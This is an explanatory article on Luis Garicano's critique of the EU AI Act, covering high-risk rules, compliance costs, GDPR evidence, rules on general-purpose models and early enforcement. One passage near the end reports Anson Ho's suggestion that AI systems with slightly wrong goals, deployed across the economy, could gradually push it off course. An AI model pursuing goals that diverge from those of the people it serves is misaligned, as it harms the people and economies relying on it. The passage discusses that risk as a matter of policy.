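# Luis Garicano's critique of the EU AI Act and the debate over delaying it

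## What is the AI Act, and what has Luis Garicano said against it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It applies directly in all 27 member states, without separate national laws. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, passed it in 2024. It entered into force that August, but most of its duties were to start later, which gave opponents time to ask for a delay. Many did so in 2025. Luis Garicano, a Spanish economist and former member of the European Parliament, was among those who wanted more than a delay.

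Garicano is professor of public policy at the London School of Economics and earlier held senior posts at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and at IE Business School in Spain. His best-known research is on how organisations use knowledge. In his "knowledge hierarchies", junior staff handle routine problems and pass only the exceptions up to experts, whose time is scarce. He sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2022 and was vice-president for economic affairs of Renew Europe, the liberal group. He was a legislator when the Commission's draft arrived, but had returned to academia by the time ChatGPT came out and lawmakers turned to the models behind it. He makes most of his case against the Act in Silicon Continent, a newsletter on Europe's economy that he started with his son, Pieter Garicano. Since August 2026 he has also been executive director of the Rhine Group,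 a think tank. Its co-chairs are Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New think tank 'Rhine Group' aims to accelerate implementation of Draghi Report* (2026).

### How the Act works

The drafters' original idea was to regulate AI by what people use it for. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants may use much the same technique, but only the ranking program can keep somebody from getting a job. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, justifies the rules partly on the grounds that these systems are opaque, because if nobody can find out why a program turned an applicant down, it is hard to tell whether the decision was unfair. The Act therefore has four levels of risk, with heavier duties at higher levels.

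The Act bans the uses at the top outright. These include social scoring, AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. The Act also bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. The original text had eight prohibitions. In 2026, legislators added a ninth, against "nudification" apps and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, starting in December of that year.

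The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, and it is the part of the Act that Garicano attacks most. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists particular uses in fields such as education, hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and that product already needs an outside safety check.

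Software that sorts CVs, one of the Commission's own examples, shows what follows. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the software and puts it on the market, has to:

- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and check that the training data suit the purpose;
- write technical documentation and make the system log its own operation;
- design the software so that a person can interpret its output and step in;
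- carry out a conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the requirements (for CV software the provider can do this itself, while some other systems need an outside body);
- sign a declaration of conformity, enter the system in an EU database, monitor it after the sale and keep the documents for ten years.

The employer who uses the software is the deployer and has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system.

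The Commission puts most AI systems in the two lower levels, which carry few duties. The main duty for "limited risk" systems is openness. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, including spam filters, are "minimal risk" and face almost no new rules.

General-purpose AI models did not fit the Act's scheme of classifying systems by use, because a model that can write, translate and program has no single use. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators gave such models a separate chapter. Every provider must document its model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act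 presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must still meet the high-risk duties for that tool.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the member states enforce nearly all the others. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates companies and imposes penalties, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and supervises the bodies that certify high-risk systems. A board of national representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum work alongside the AI Office in Brussels, mostly to coordinate and advise.

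In an October 2024 post on Silicon Continent, Pieter Garicano put the number of authorities at more than 55, which is roughly two per member state plus the AI Office. Luis Garicano has since used the figure of 55 in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. A start-up registers its system in one EU database, but he mentioned the 55 authorities right after the duty to register, which could leave a listener thinking that the founder must register 55 times. The count is a fair measure of how many offices will interpret the law, but a poor guide to how many any single company will deal with.

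The maximum fine depends on the breach. For a banned practice it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities false or misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Pieter Garicano missed this when he warned the founder of an imaginary start-up of a fine up to "the higher of" €15 million and 3% of revenue. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules.

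Legislators spread the start of these duties over three years. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* gives the range as six to 36 months after entry into force, which produced this calendar:

| Date in the Act as first adopted | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to give staff who work with AI enough understanding of it |
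| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; the rules on authorities and on most fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the high-risk duties for uses in Annex III; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The high-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

The rules due on the first two dates took effect on schedule. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises that law in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

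### What Garicano has written, and what others wrote

The Garicanos, father and son, both write for Silicon Continent, sometimes with guests, so critics and defenders of the Act can easily attribute a statement to the wrong Garicano. The case against the Act appears in five texts from 2024 and 2025.

- October 2024: the newsletter's first long treatment of the Act. Pieter Garicano wrote it, in the first person. Luis credited it to Pieter in an online thread, while promoting it as "our post". It goes through the law article by article and concludes that the EU should start again from scratch.
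- July 2025: Luis Garicano and the financier Jesús Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, urge Europe to give up the race to build frontier models and become a fast adopter of other people's. For that, they write, the EU must at a minimum remove Article 6 and Annex III of the Act.
- September 2025: Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* is Luis Garicano's fullest statement on the subject, and he has since spoken of it as his own. Most of what is distinctive in his position, above all the account of why Brussels does not correct its laws, comes from here.
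- Autumn 2025: the Epoch AI interview, with the economist Andrei Potlogea and the researcher Anson Ho. Garicano discusses studies from August and September 2025 as new and refers listeners to his September post. He repeats the case, with one concession about the largest models.
- November 2025: Luis Garicano, Holmström and Petit, in *The Constitution of Innovation*, set out a manifesto for an EU that does less and puts prosperity first. Bengt Holmström is a Nobel laureate in economics and Nicolas Petit a scholar of competition law. The Act gets a brief mention, as a recent case of a long habit of overregulation.

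Garicano and Saa-Requejo's July 2025 demand would affect more than manufacturing and health care, the fields they say the provisions "govern". It would remove Article 6, which makes any system high-risk, whether through its use or through the product it belongs to. Without Article 6, no system would be classed as high-risk, including software used in schools and hiring. They propose reviewing harms after they occur instead of requiring approval beforehand, with sunset clauses that let a rule lapse unless somebody has demonstrated harm.

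The concession in the Epoch AI interview matters for anyone who wants to state his view fairly. Ho asked whether the most powerful models, built by a handful of rich companies, might not need closer supervision. Garicano answered that the systemic-risk category was perhaps "a different story" and that very large systems "do deserve additional scrutiny". His quarrel is mainly with the rules on uses. (He is less reliable on dates: in the same conversation he has the Act passing in the spring of 2023, about a year too early.)

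Not every Silicon Continent post represents Luis Garicano's views, because the newsletter's writers sometimes disagree. His strategy for Europe rests on a conjecture that AI models will become a cheap commodity and that the profits will go to the firms that apply them well. Pieter Garicano and Grimm (2026) cast doubt on that idea in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. They argue that people find it painful to go back to an older model after using a better one, and that small differences in capability can bring enormous differences in reward.

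In 2026, Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo called the earlier prescription "incomplete" in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*. They had assumed that companies would spring up to apply AI once the EU removed its excess rules, and they no longer thought this was enough. They now wanted governments to create demand by buying AI tools for hospitals, schools and armies. They also proposed a digital tax that large technology firms could pay in part by funding joint ventures with European partners. They stressed that the 2025 essay's proposed rules on open standards and interoperability, which would let European users switch AI suppliers, were still necessary.

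Garicano made related points in two interviews later in the year. In Il Foglio's *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* (2026), he called the "Brussels effect", the hope that European rules become the world's standard, "a crazy idea". His example was the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and he did not name the AI Act. Asked whether Europe needs a period of deregulation, he called the word "controversial" and blamed national rules added on top of European ones. In October he told Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on Why Europe Fell Behind*, that Europe had missed the information-technology revolution and looked likely to miss the AI revolution. The obstacles he named early in that conversation were the difficulty of hiring and firing, slow bankruptcy proceedings and firms' trouble growing. Those problems are much older than the AI Act, and they make it harder to tell how much any one digital law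 contributes to Europe's lag.

### His case in three claims

Garicano's most concrete objection is to the Act's breadth and cost. He thinks the high-risk category includes some of the most useful things AI could do, and his usual example is a tutor that adapts lessons to each child. In his view, complying with the Act's duties is a fixed cost that Google can absorb but a start-up cannot, and he cites research on the GDPR as evidence of how such costs affect young companies.

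He also thinks the law came too early, both for the technology and for Europe's AI industry. Legislators had nearly finished a law for an older kind of AI when ChatGPT appeared, and they hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models. In the manifesto, Garicano and colleagues also object that the EU set technical conditions for entering the market before Europe had "even created one major AI company".

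Garicano's last claim is about the EU's institutions more than the law. The EU's budget is about 1% of its members' income, so officials in Brussels have little money to spend, and Garicano says the ambitious ones make their careers by passing rules. The people who would have to dismantle the Act are the same people who fought over its details, and undoing it would mean admitting a mistake. In Silicon Continent he points out that the Commission already has the power to move uses out of the high-risk class, but he doesn't expect it to do so on its own initiative.

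## Are the rules for high-risk uses as broad and costly as he says?

Garicano's complaint that the high-risk rules reach too far starts from his view of where AI's economic value will come from. He told Epoch AI that the key distinction is between AI that needs supervision and AI that works alone. A lawyer with an AI assistant gets through contracts faster but still has to check them, so the lawyer's time limits how much work gets done. Once an AI can do the whole job, that limit disappears, and Garicano expects output to jump suddenly after a period of small gains.

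Pieter Garicano made the rest of the argument in October 2024. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, any AI that can make a decision affecting somebody will be high-risk under the Act, while programs that filter spam or tidy up prose will face almost no rules. He compared the fixed cost of compliance to requiring everyone who makes cookies to buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford but a local bakery cannot. He argued that Europe would therefore keep the small gains from AI but make the large ones expensive, and that big established companies would do most of the remaining innovation. He also asked what would have happened to the dishwasher if governments in the mid-19th century had classed home appliances as a high-risk use of electricity.

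The rule of thumb is too broad. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe Annex III as an exhaustive list of uses within eight fields, which the Commission can change only by a formal amending act. The list does not include agents that write software or book travel, though they make many decisions that affect people. Luis Garicano told Epoch AI that Europeans might not be allowed AI help in negotiating with a landlord. Annex III covers legal AI only when courts, arbitrators and similar bodies use it to research or apply the law, so an AI that advises a tenant is not on the list.

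Nor does autonomy decide the matter. Under the draft guidelines only the system's intended purpose counts, and a provider cannot escape by adding a human reviewer. Autonomy comes in through the exemptions in Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

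- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
- it prepares the ground for somebody else's assessment.

All of these describe assistants, so an AI that makes the decision itself doesn't benefit from them. The Commission would also judge a chain of linked agents as a single system. So within the listed fields Pieter Garicano has a point, because the law is stricter on software that makes decisions than on software that helps a person make them.

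It is less clear whether the law also brings back the human bottleneck. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. But it does not require anyone to approve each output, and the oversight has to suit the system's level of autonomy. As worded, the article would allow a company to have AI handle routine cases and staff handle the exceptions, which is close to the arrangement in Garicano's own research on knowledge hierarchies.

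Electrical appliances such as the dishwasher did come under safety testing. In the United States, insurers worried about fires backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began work in 1894. But the testing came after the products, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the same order for AI. Defenders of early rules prefer other precedents. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, cites aviation and pharmaceuticals as industries in which strict regulation helped innovation. A fair reader might not put much weight on any of these analogies without first asking how errors come to light. Faulty software that puts a pupil in the wrong class is harder to notice than a burning toaster, and the pupil may never find out.

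### The AI tutor

Luis Garicano's usual example, an AI tutor that adapts to each child, comes from an American entrepreneur he met in Palo Alto. According to Silicon Continent, the man would not enter the European market because his product would soon be illegal there. That misstates the law, because high-risk status imposes duties, not a ban. But Garicano is right that the tool looks high-risk. An adaptive tutor is designed to steer learning, and point 3(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes in schools, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

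Grimm describes a simpler case in *Let Europeans use AI*. A maths teacher gives pupils a weekly quiz, and a program then generates homework at each pupil's level. Grimm built such a tool in 20 minutes and argues that it would fall under the same point.

The European Commission takes a narrower view in its draft examples for education. It counts a learning assistant as high-risk if the teacher uses its reports in setting final grades. It excludes a language app that people use voluntarily and that leads to no certificate. It also excludes a companion for pupils with dyslexia, autism or ADHD that builds a personal learning path and adjusts the pace in real time, provided that nobody uses it to set grades or assess learning. That companion closely resembles Garicano's tutor. On this reading, Grimm's homework tool might not be high-risk either, if the quiz marks don't go into the school report.

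A founder could not rely on that with much confidence, because the examples are a draft, guidelines do not bind courts, and the law's text mentions steering as well as grading. Article 6(3) may not help either, because a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and a program that tracks each pupil's weaknesses probably profiles them. The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published the draft only in May. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, thinks the law is broadly proportionate, but his *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls its risk categories "crude" and gives this part of the education list as the example.

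Pieter Garicano listed 14 things that a start-up must do before it can release an AI teacher. His descriptions of 11 of them match the text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Duty on the list | Does it fall on a European start-up? |
|---|---|
| Risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logging, interpretable output, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management, ten years of record-keeping | Yes |
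| Declaration of conformity, registration in the EU database | Yes |
| Conformity assessment with "a designated authority", and a certificate | In part: the start-up assesses its own system |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No: only on providers based outside the EU |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No: on certain deployers, such as public schools |

The mistake about conformity assessment matters most, because a start-up would have to pay for an outside audit and wait for it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which shows the article as adopted in 2024, sets out an "internal control" procedure for providers of education systems that involves no outside body. The Commission could later require an outside check through a further legal act. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* makes clear that the impact assessment under Article 27 is the school's job,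 though a school may well ask its supplier to do some of the work. The entrepreneur in Palo Alto, unlike a founder in Madrid, would need the authorised representative.

Luis Garicano also told Epoch AI that the Act requires training data to be free of errors, and objected that no such data exist, least of all on the internet. Article 10 requires data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible", a qualification he mentioned once and then dropped. The qualification does not remove his worry, because a founder who builds on another company's language model cannot inspect its training data.

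He is right that the Act bans one feature, the use of AI to infer pupils' emotions and respond to their frustration. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* also limit emotion recognition to systems that use biometric data, and the Commission reads the ban the same way. A school's AI tutor may therefore offer an easier problem after four wrong answers in a row, though it may not use a webcam to check a child's face for signs of annoyance. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* notes that the ban still rules out some kinds of educational pilots that people have explored elsewhere.

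Some of the burdens Garicano lists for the AI tutor come from the GDPR. He cites the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions and concludes that a fully automated tutor needs human review at each step. That right covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, and choosing the next exercise probably does not. Repealing the AI Act would leave the GDPR in place.

### The bank teller

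Pieter Garicano opened his post by claiming that an AI bank teller needs two humans to monitor it. He meant a teller that uses real-time biometric data. He quoted the rule from the Act's preamble but left out the start of the sentence, which limits the rule to "certain biometric identification systems". The binding version, Article 14(5), covers only the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those are remote biometric identification systems, which use AI to identify people by comparing, say, a face with a database, typically from a distance and without the person taking part.

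Point 1(a) expressly excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The Act's preamble, which the data-protection firm DATUREX quotes, mentions confirming identity for access to a service. When a customer puts in a bank card and looks into a camera, the system is confirming their identity for that purpose, so the two-person rule does not apply.

The two-person rule would apply to a bank whose cameras identified people as they came through the door. Two members of staff would have to confirm a match before the bank acted on it, which is much less than monitoring an AI teller. According to the passage that Pieter Garicano quoted from, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because of the harm a false match can do, and one of the two may be the person already operating the system. An AI teller that judged whether customers were creditworthy would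 be high-risk for that reason, but only the ordinary oversight duties would apply. Pieter Garicano's example is therefore wrong as he put it, and his father's September 2025 post does not use it.

### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000. It expected the requirements to cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

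Those sums leave out the cost that would hurt a young company most, which is setting up a quality management system. A study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. A maker of medical devices already has such a system and can adapt it, while a three-person start-up has to build one. Article 17 lets providers scale the system to their size, so a tiny firm should pay less. Still, this is the fixed cost that the Garicanos complain about, and the estimate comes from the Commission's own evidence.

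Estimates of how many systems are high-risk vary. Meyers expects a "small minority". In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Munich compared 106 AI systems in use at companies with the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not tell for the other 40%. The final law's exemptions should lower the number of high-risk systems, though companies can now dispute whether an exemption applies. A count of systems does not settle the Garicanos' claim that the heavy duties fall on the most valuable uses, because a tutor for every child would count as one system.

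Larger cost totals deserve suspicion. An industry op-ed in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), has one such total in its headline. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, reached the same total in 2021 by applying the extra cost of high-risk systems to all spending on AI. Researchers at CEPS, whose numbers it used, objected that most AI would not be high-risk.

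The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody has yet measured their effect on companies, and the only evidence is informed opinion. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, says in Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that a short and clear list of high-risk uses might have been more manageable. He also wishes the law had "real, courageous exemptions" for small and medium-sized firms.

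Part of the cost comes from caution, which cost estimates don't capture. Pieter Garicano says he heard of a government department that built a chatbot to search its own archives, until its lawyers advised switching it off. He gives no names, and searching an archive is not in itself listed as a high-risk use. But a provider that wrongly decides its system is exempt risks a fine, which gives lawyers a reason to say no. Meyers adds that investors must consider that the Commission can add new uses to the list after they have funded a product.

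### The evidence from the GDPR

Luis Garicano has no data on the AI Act itself, so he argues from the GDPR. He told Epoch AI that all 15 papers on that law had found less venture capital, fewer start-ups and higher compliance costs. In the manifesto, he and his colleagues give one number, a 26% fall in EU technology venture investment relative to the US.

They cite *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), which compares European ventures with those in the US and the rest of the world before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The number of deals and the money raised both fell in Europe relative to elsewhere, with the largest losses among newer firms, firms that depend on data and firms that sell to consumers. The comparison accounts for worldwide swings in venture funding, but not for other troubles that affected only Europe in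 the same months.

A second paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), looks at American investors. They made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and favoured ventures closer to home. They also relied more on joint deals, often led by a European investor, which made up for part of the loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the drop in their investment at 13% and counts nearly 100,000 deals in the data (ITIF, 2025).

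Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, objects in *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'* (2025) that the data in both papers stop in April 2019, less than a year after the GDPR took effect. He is right about the period, since even the 2025 paper uses data only from 2014 to 2019. The finding of an early fall still stands, but the papers cannot show whether investors came back once they understood the rules. ITIF nonetheless wrote in December 2025 that European venture investment "has fallen by 26 percent" since the GDPR's enactment, as if the figure described the whole period.

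Mantelero also dismisses the evidence on GDPR costs in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Garicano takes his claim that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU companies by 20% relative to American ones from that report. The figure originates in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024), which used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their processing by 15%, compared with similar American firms. The researchers used an economic model to infer the 20% from those cuts and did not observe it directly. But their data cover a longer period, which makes the study harder to dismiss on Mantelero's grounds.

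This evidence is better for judging how a fixed cost burdens young companies than for judging the total effect of the AI Act, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to a short list of uses.

The other replies concern Europe's lag as a whole. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) that Europe had only 22% of the world's high-tech research spending in 2003, against 55% for the US, and that its share had fallen to 18% ten years later, before the GDPR applied or anyone had proposed an AI Act. Bruegel also offers the counterexample of China, whose companies face strict and frequently changing rules but whose best models are about two months behind America's. The comparison with China is weaker evidence than the spending figures, because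 China's rules mostly concern content and data, and its private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was more than double the EU's.

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one. In a 2024 law review article, she attributes America's lead to deeper features of its legal and technological system that the EU has not managed to copy. Garicano agrees with more of this than his tone suggests, since he also blames obstacles that predate digital law. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a CERRE paper whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, takes the middle view that a rule's effect on innovation depends on its design. It credits Europe's mandatory GSM standard with helping Nokia and Ericsson lead the world in mobile networks, but says the GDPR seems to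 have pushed firms from radical innovation towards smaller improvements.

Bradford and Bruegel make a good case that repealing the high-risk rules would not close the gap with the US. But Bruegel concedes that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately, which could matter to a founder deciding whether to sell an AI tutor to schools in Europe.

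## Were general-purpose models regulated too early?

The founder of an AI tutor would probably build it on a language model trained by another company, which has its own duties under the Act. Garicano thinks legislators wrote those duties in a panic, before Europe had much of an AI industry to regulate.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page details. Providers must give firms that build on their models enough information to meet their own obligations, which partly helps a founder who cannot inspect the training data. Their copyright policies must respect opt-outs by authors and publishers who don't want AI companies to use their work. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*,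 a start-up that only fine-tunes a model, by training it further on its own examples, becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

Under the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. It significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it can spread at scale through products built on the models. The extra duties on risk, incidents and security apply only to models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that the tests providers must run include adversarial ones, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

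### The 10^25 threshold

Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 operations, which is why companies train such models on thousands of chips. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

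Garicano named GPT-4 and Llama as models above the threshold. GPT-4 is above it on the usual estimates. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is also above it, but the smaller Llama models are not. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

The threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, for instance because it has many users. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. It can do this through a delegated act, without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can block the act. The July 2026 amendments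 left the threshold at 10^25. If it stays fixed, it will gradually catch less remarkable models as computation gets cheaper, and miss some capable ones as training gets more efficient.

### What legislators had written before ChatGPT

For his history of the chapter, Garicano relies on Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's lead drafter, who gave an interview to the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025. As Silicon Continent relays it, ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finishing its draft, creating "enormous time pressure" and feeding "apocalyptic scenarios". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk was among those who signed it. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke to Parliament about the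 risk of human extinction from AI. The terms of both the Commission and Parliament were about to end, and Mazzini says everyone was keen to pass a law fast. (He now wants to stop the law or change it substantially.)

Garicano concludes that lawmakers "bolted" a section on general-purpose models onto a nearly finished law, and that they should have started a separate process instead. The successive drafts show that the section developed over a longer period than his account suggests.

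| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia's presidency | Outside the law in itself; a company that put it to a regulated use would carry the duties |
| May 2022 | Council draft under France's presidency | Developers would meet some of the high-risk requirements if others might use their system for a high-risk purpose |
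| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Similar, but only after the Commission had adapted the requirements in a further act; no duties for developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for "foundation models", whatever their use |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for all general-purpose models, with more above 10^25 |

Mazzini's "week" is accurate, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But by then the Council's drafts had addressed general-purpose AI for a year, and the Council had already switched from excluding it to including it. The earlier approach was not obviously lighter either. It would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to a large developer's general-purpose system because a customer might use it to sort CVs.

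The two-tier scheme and the threshold do date from after ChatGPT's release, and negotiators settled them in late 2023, so the charge of haste has some merit there. But the alarm met opposition in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, asked for self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct. Garicano also told Epoch AI that "the two drafts" were finished in November 2022, which would mean the open letter interrupted work that was already settled. Parliament did not adopt its position until seven months later, so its members were still drafting when the letter arrived.

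Garicano also complains that lawmakers never adapted the Act's risk categories to generative AI. The strictest rules on models do differ from the rest of the law, because they depend on what a model can do rather than what a system is for. But a law that looked only at intended uses would miss the risks that worry people most about the largest models, such as hacking, because no provider lists those as an intended purpose.

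### Does any of it bind?

Garicano describes the result as "hundreds of pages of guidelines, codes, and templates", none of them binding. He is right about the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Jones Day (2025) describes it as voluntary, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. But Articles 53 and 55 are binding law, and a provider that breaks them risks a fine. He is also wrong to include templates, because Article 53 requires providers to use the AI Office's template for their training-data summary.

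Companies can refuse to sign the code, but it has some legal weight too. Providers that neither follow it nor meet an official European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. As adopted in 2024, the Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Most large developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All this supports a milder version of Garicano's complaint. The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so the practical content is in a code that no legislature voted on. Putting that content in the Act would have made it harder to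 change, which is his criticism of the rest of the law.

Garicano's objection that Europe had no major AI company to regulate depends on what counts as major. Investors valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion in September 2025, which is large for a European start-up but tiny compared with OpenAI's valuation. He also cites a count of large models from 2024, with 40 from the US, 15 from China and three from the EU. The duties on models did not apply until August 2025, so they can hardly explain that gap, though companies may have anticipated them. European Commission guidance confirms that the duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so for now the strictest ones fall mainly on American companies. A European start-up would face those only if it grew large enough to train a model on a similar scale.

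### From safety to "value capture"

That last point is close to the one that led Garicano to make a concession to Epoch AI about very large systems. Anson Ho had also suggested that AI systems with slightly wrong goals, deployed throughout the economy, could gradually push it off course. In reply, Garicano mentioned the Act's adversarial tests without objecting to them, but he did not say whether Article 55 requires too much, too little or about the right amount.

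A few months earlier he had sounded quite different. In July 2025 Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote that the EU's regulatory impulse "must pivot from safety to value capture". Their worry was that a few American model companies would lock in European customers and keep the profits. They wanted the EU to require three things of companies selling foundation models in Europe:

- standard interfaces (APIs), so that a customer could change supplier without costly retraining;
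- data portability, so that a customer could take away the data it had used for fine-tuning;
- no exclusive deals.

Their precedent was PSD2, the EU payments law that made banks open their interfaces to other financial firms.

The two positions can be consistent, because someone could want safety checks on a few dozen very large models, competition rules for everyone who sells a model, and no special rules for uses such as tutoring. On that reading, the interview is a correction to the essay's slogan, and "pivot" was too strong a word.

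In the essay, Garicano and Saa-Requejo listed Article 52 as a good candidate for removal, which is harder to reconcile with the interview. They described it as a set of transparency, logging and conformity-assessment duties, but in the final Act it is the procedure for classifying models with systemic risk. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo may have been using the numbering of the 2021 draft, in which Article 52 covered transparency for chatbots and deepfakes. Removing the current article would take away the means of finding the systems that Garicano says need scrutiny.

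In the same essay, Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that Europe should stop regulating hypothetical harms and review AI after the fact. This is in tension with compulsory interfaces, which would be a rule against a monopoly that does not exist yet. They defend the rule with the example of social media, where regulators acted only after the biggest platforms had locked in their users. That is reasonable, but people who favour early safety rules make the same argument. PSD2 is also an imperfect guide, because a bank's interface does a few stable things, such as showing a balance or starting a payment, while what a model can do changes every few months.

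### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Even then, its powers covered only newer models, because those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The unit that would use the powers had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Garicano had written in September 2025 that EU officials were already struggling to staff AI offices.

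Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

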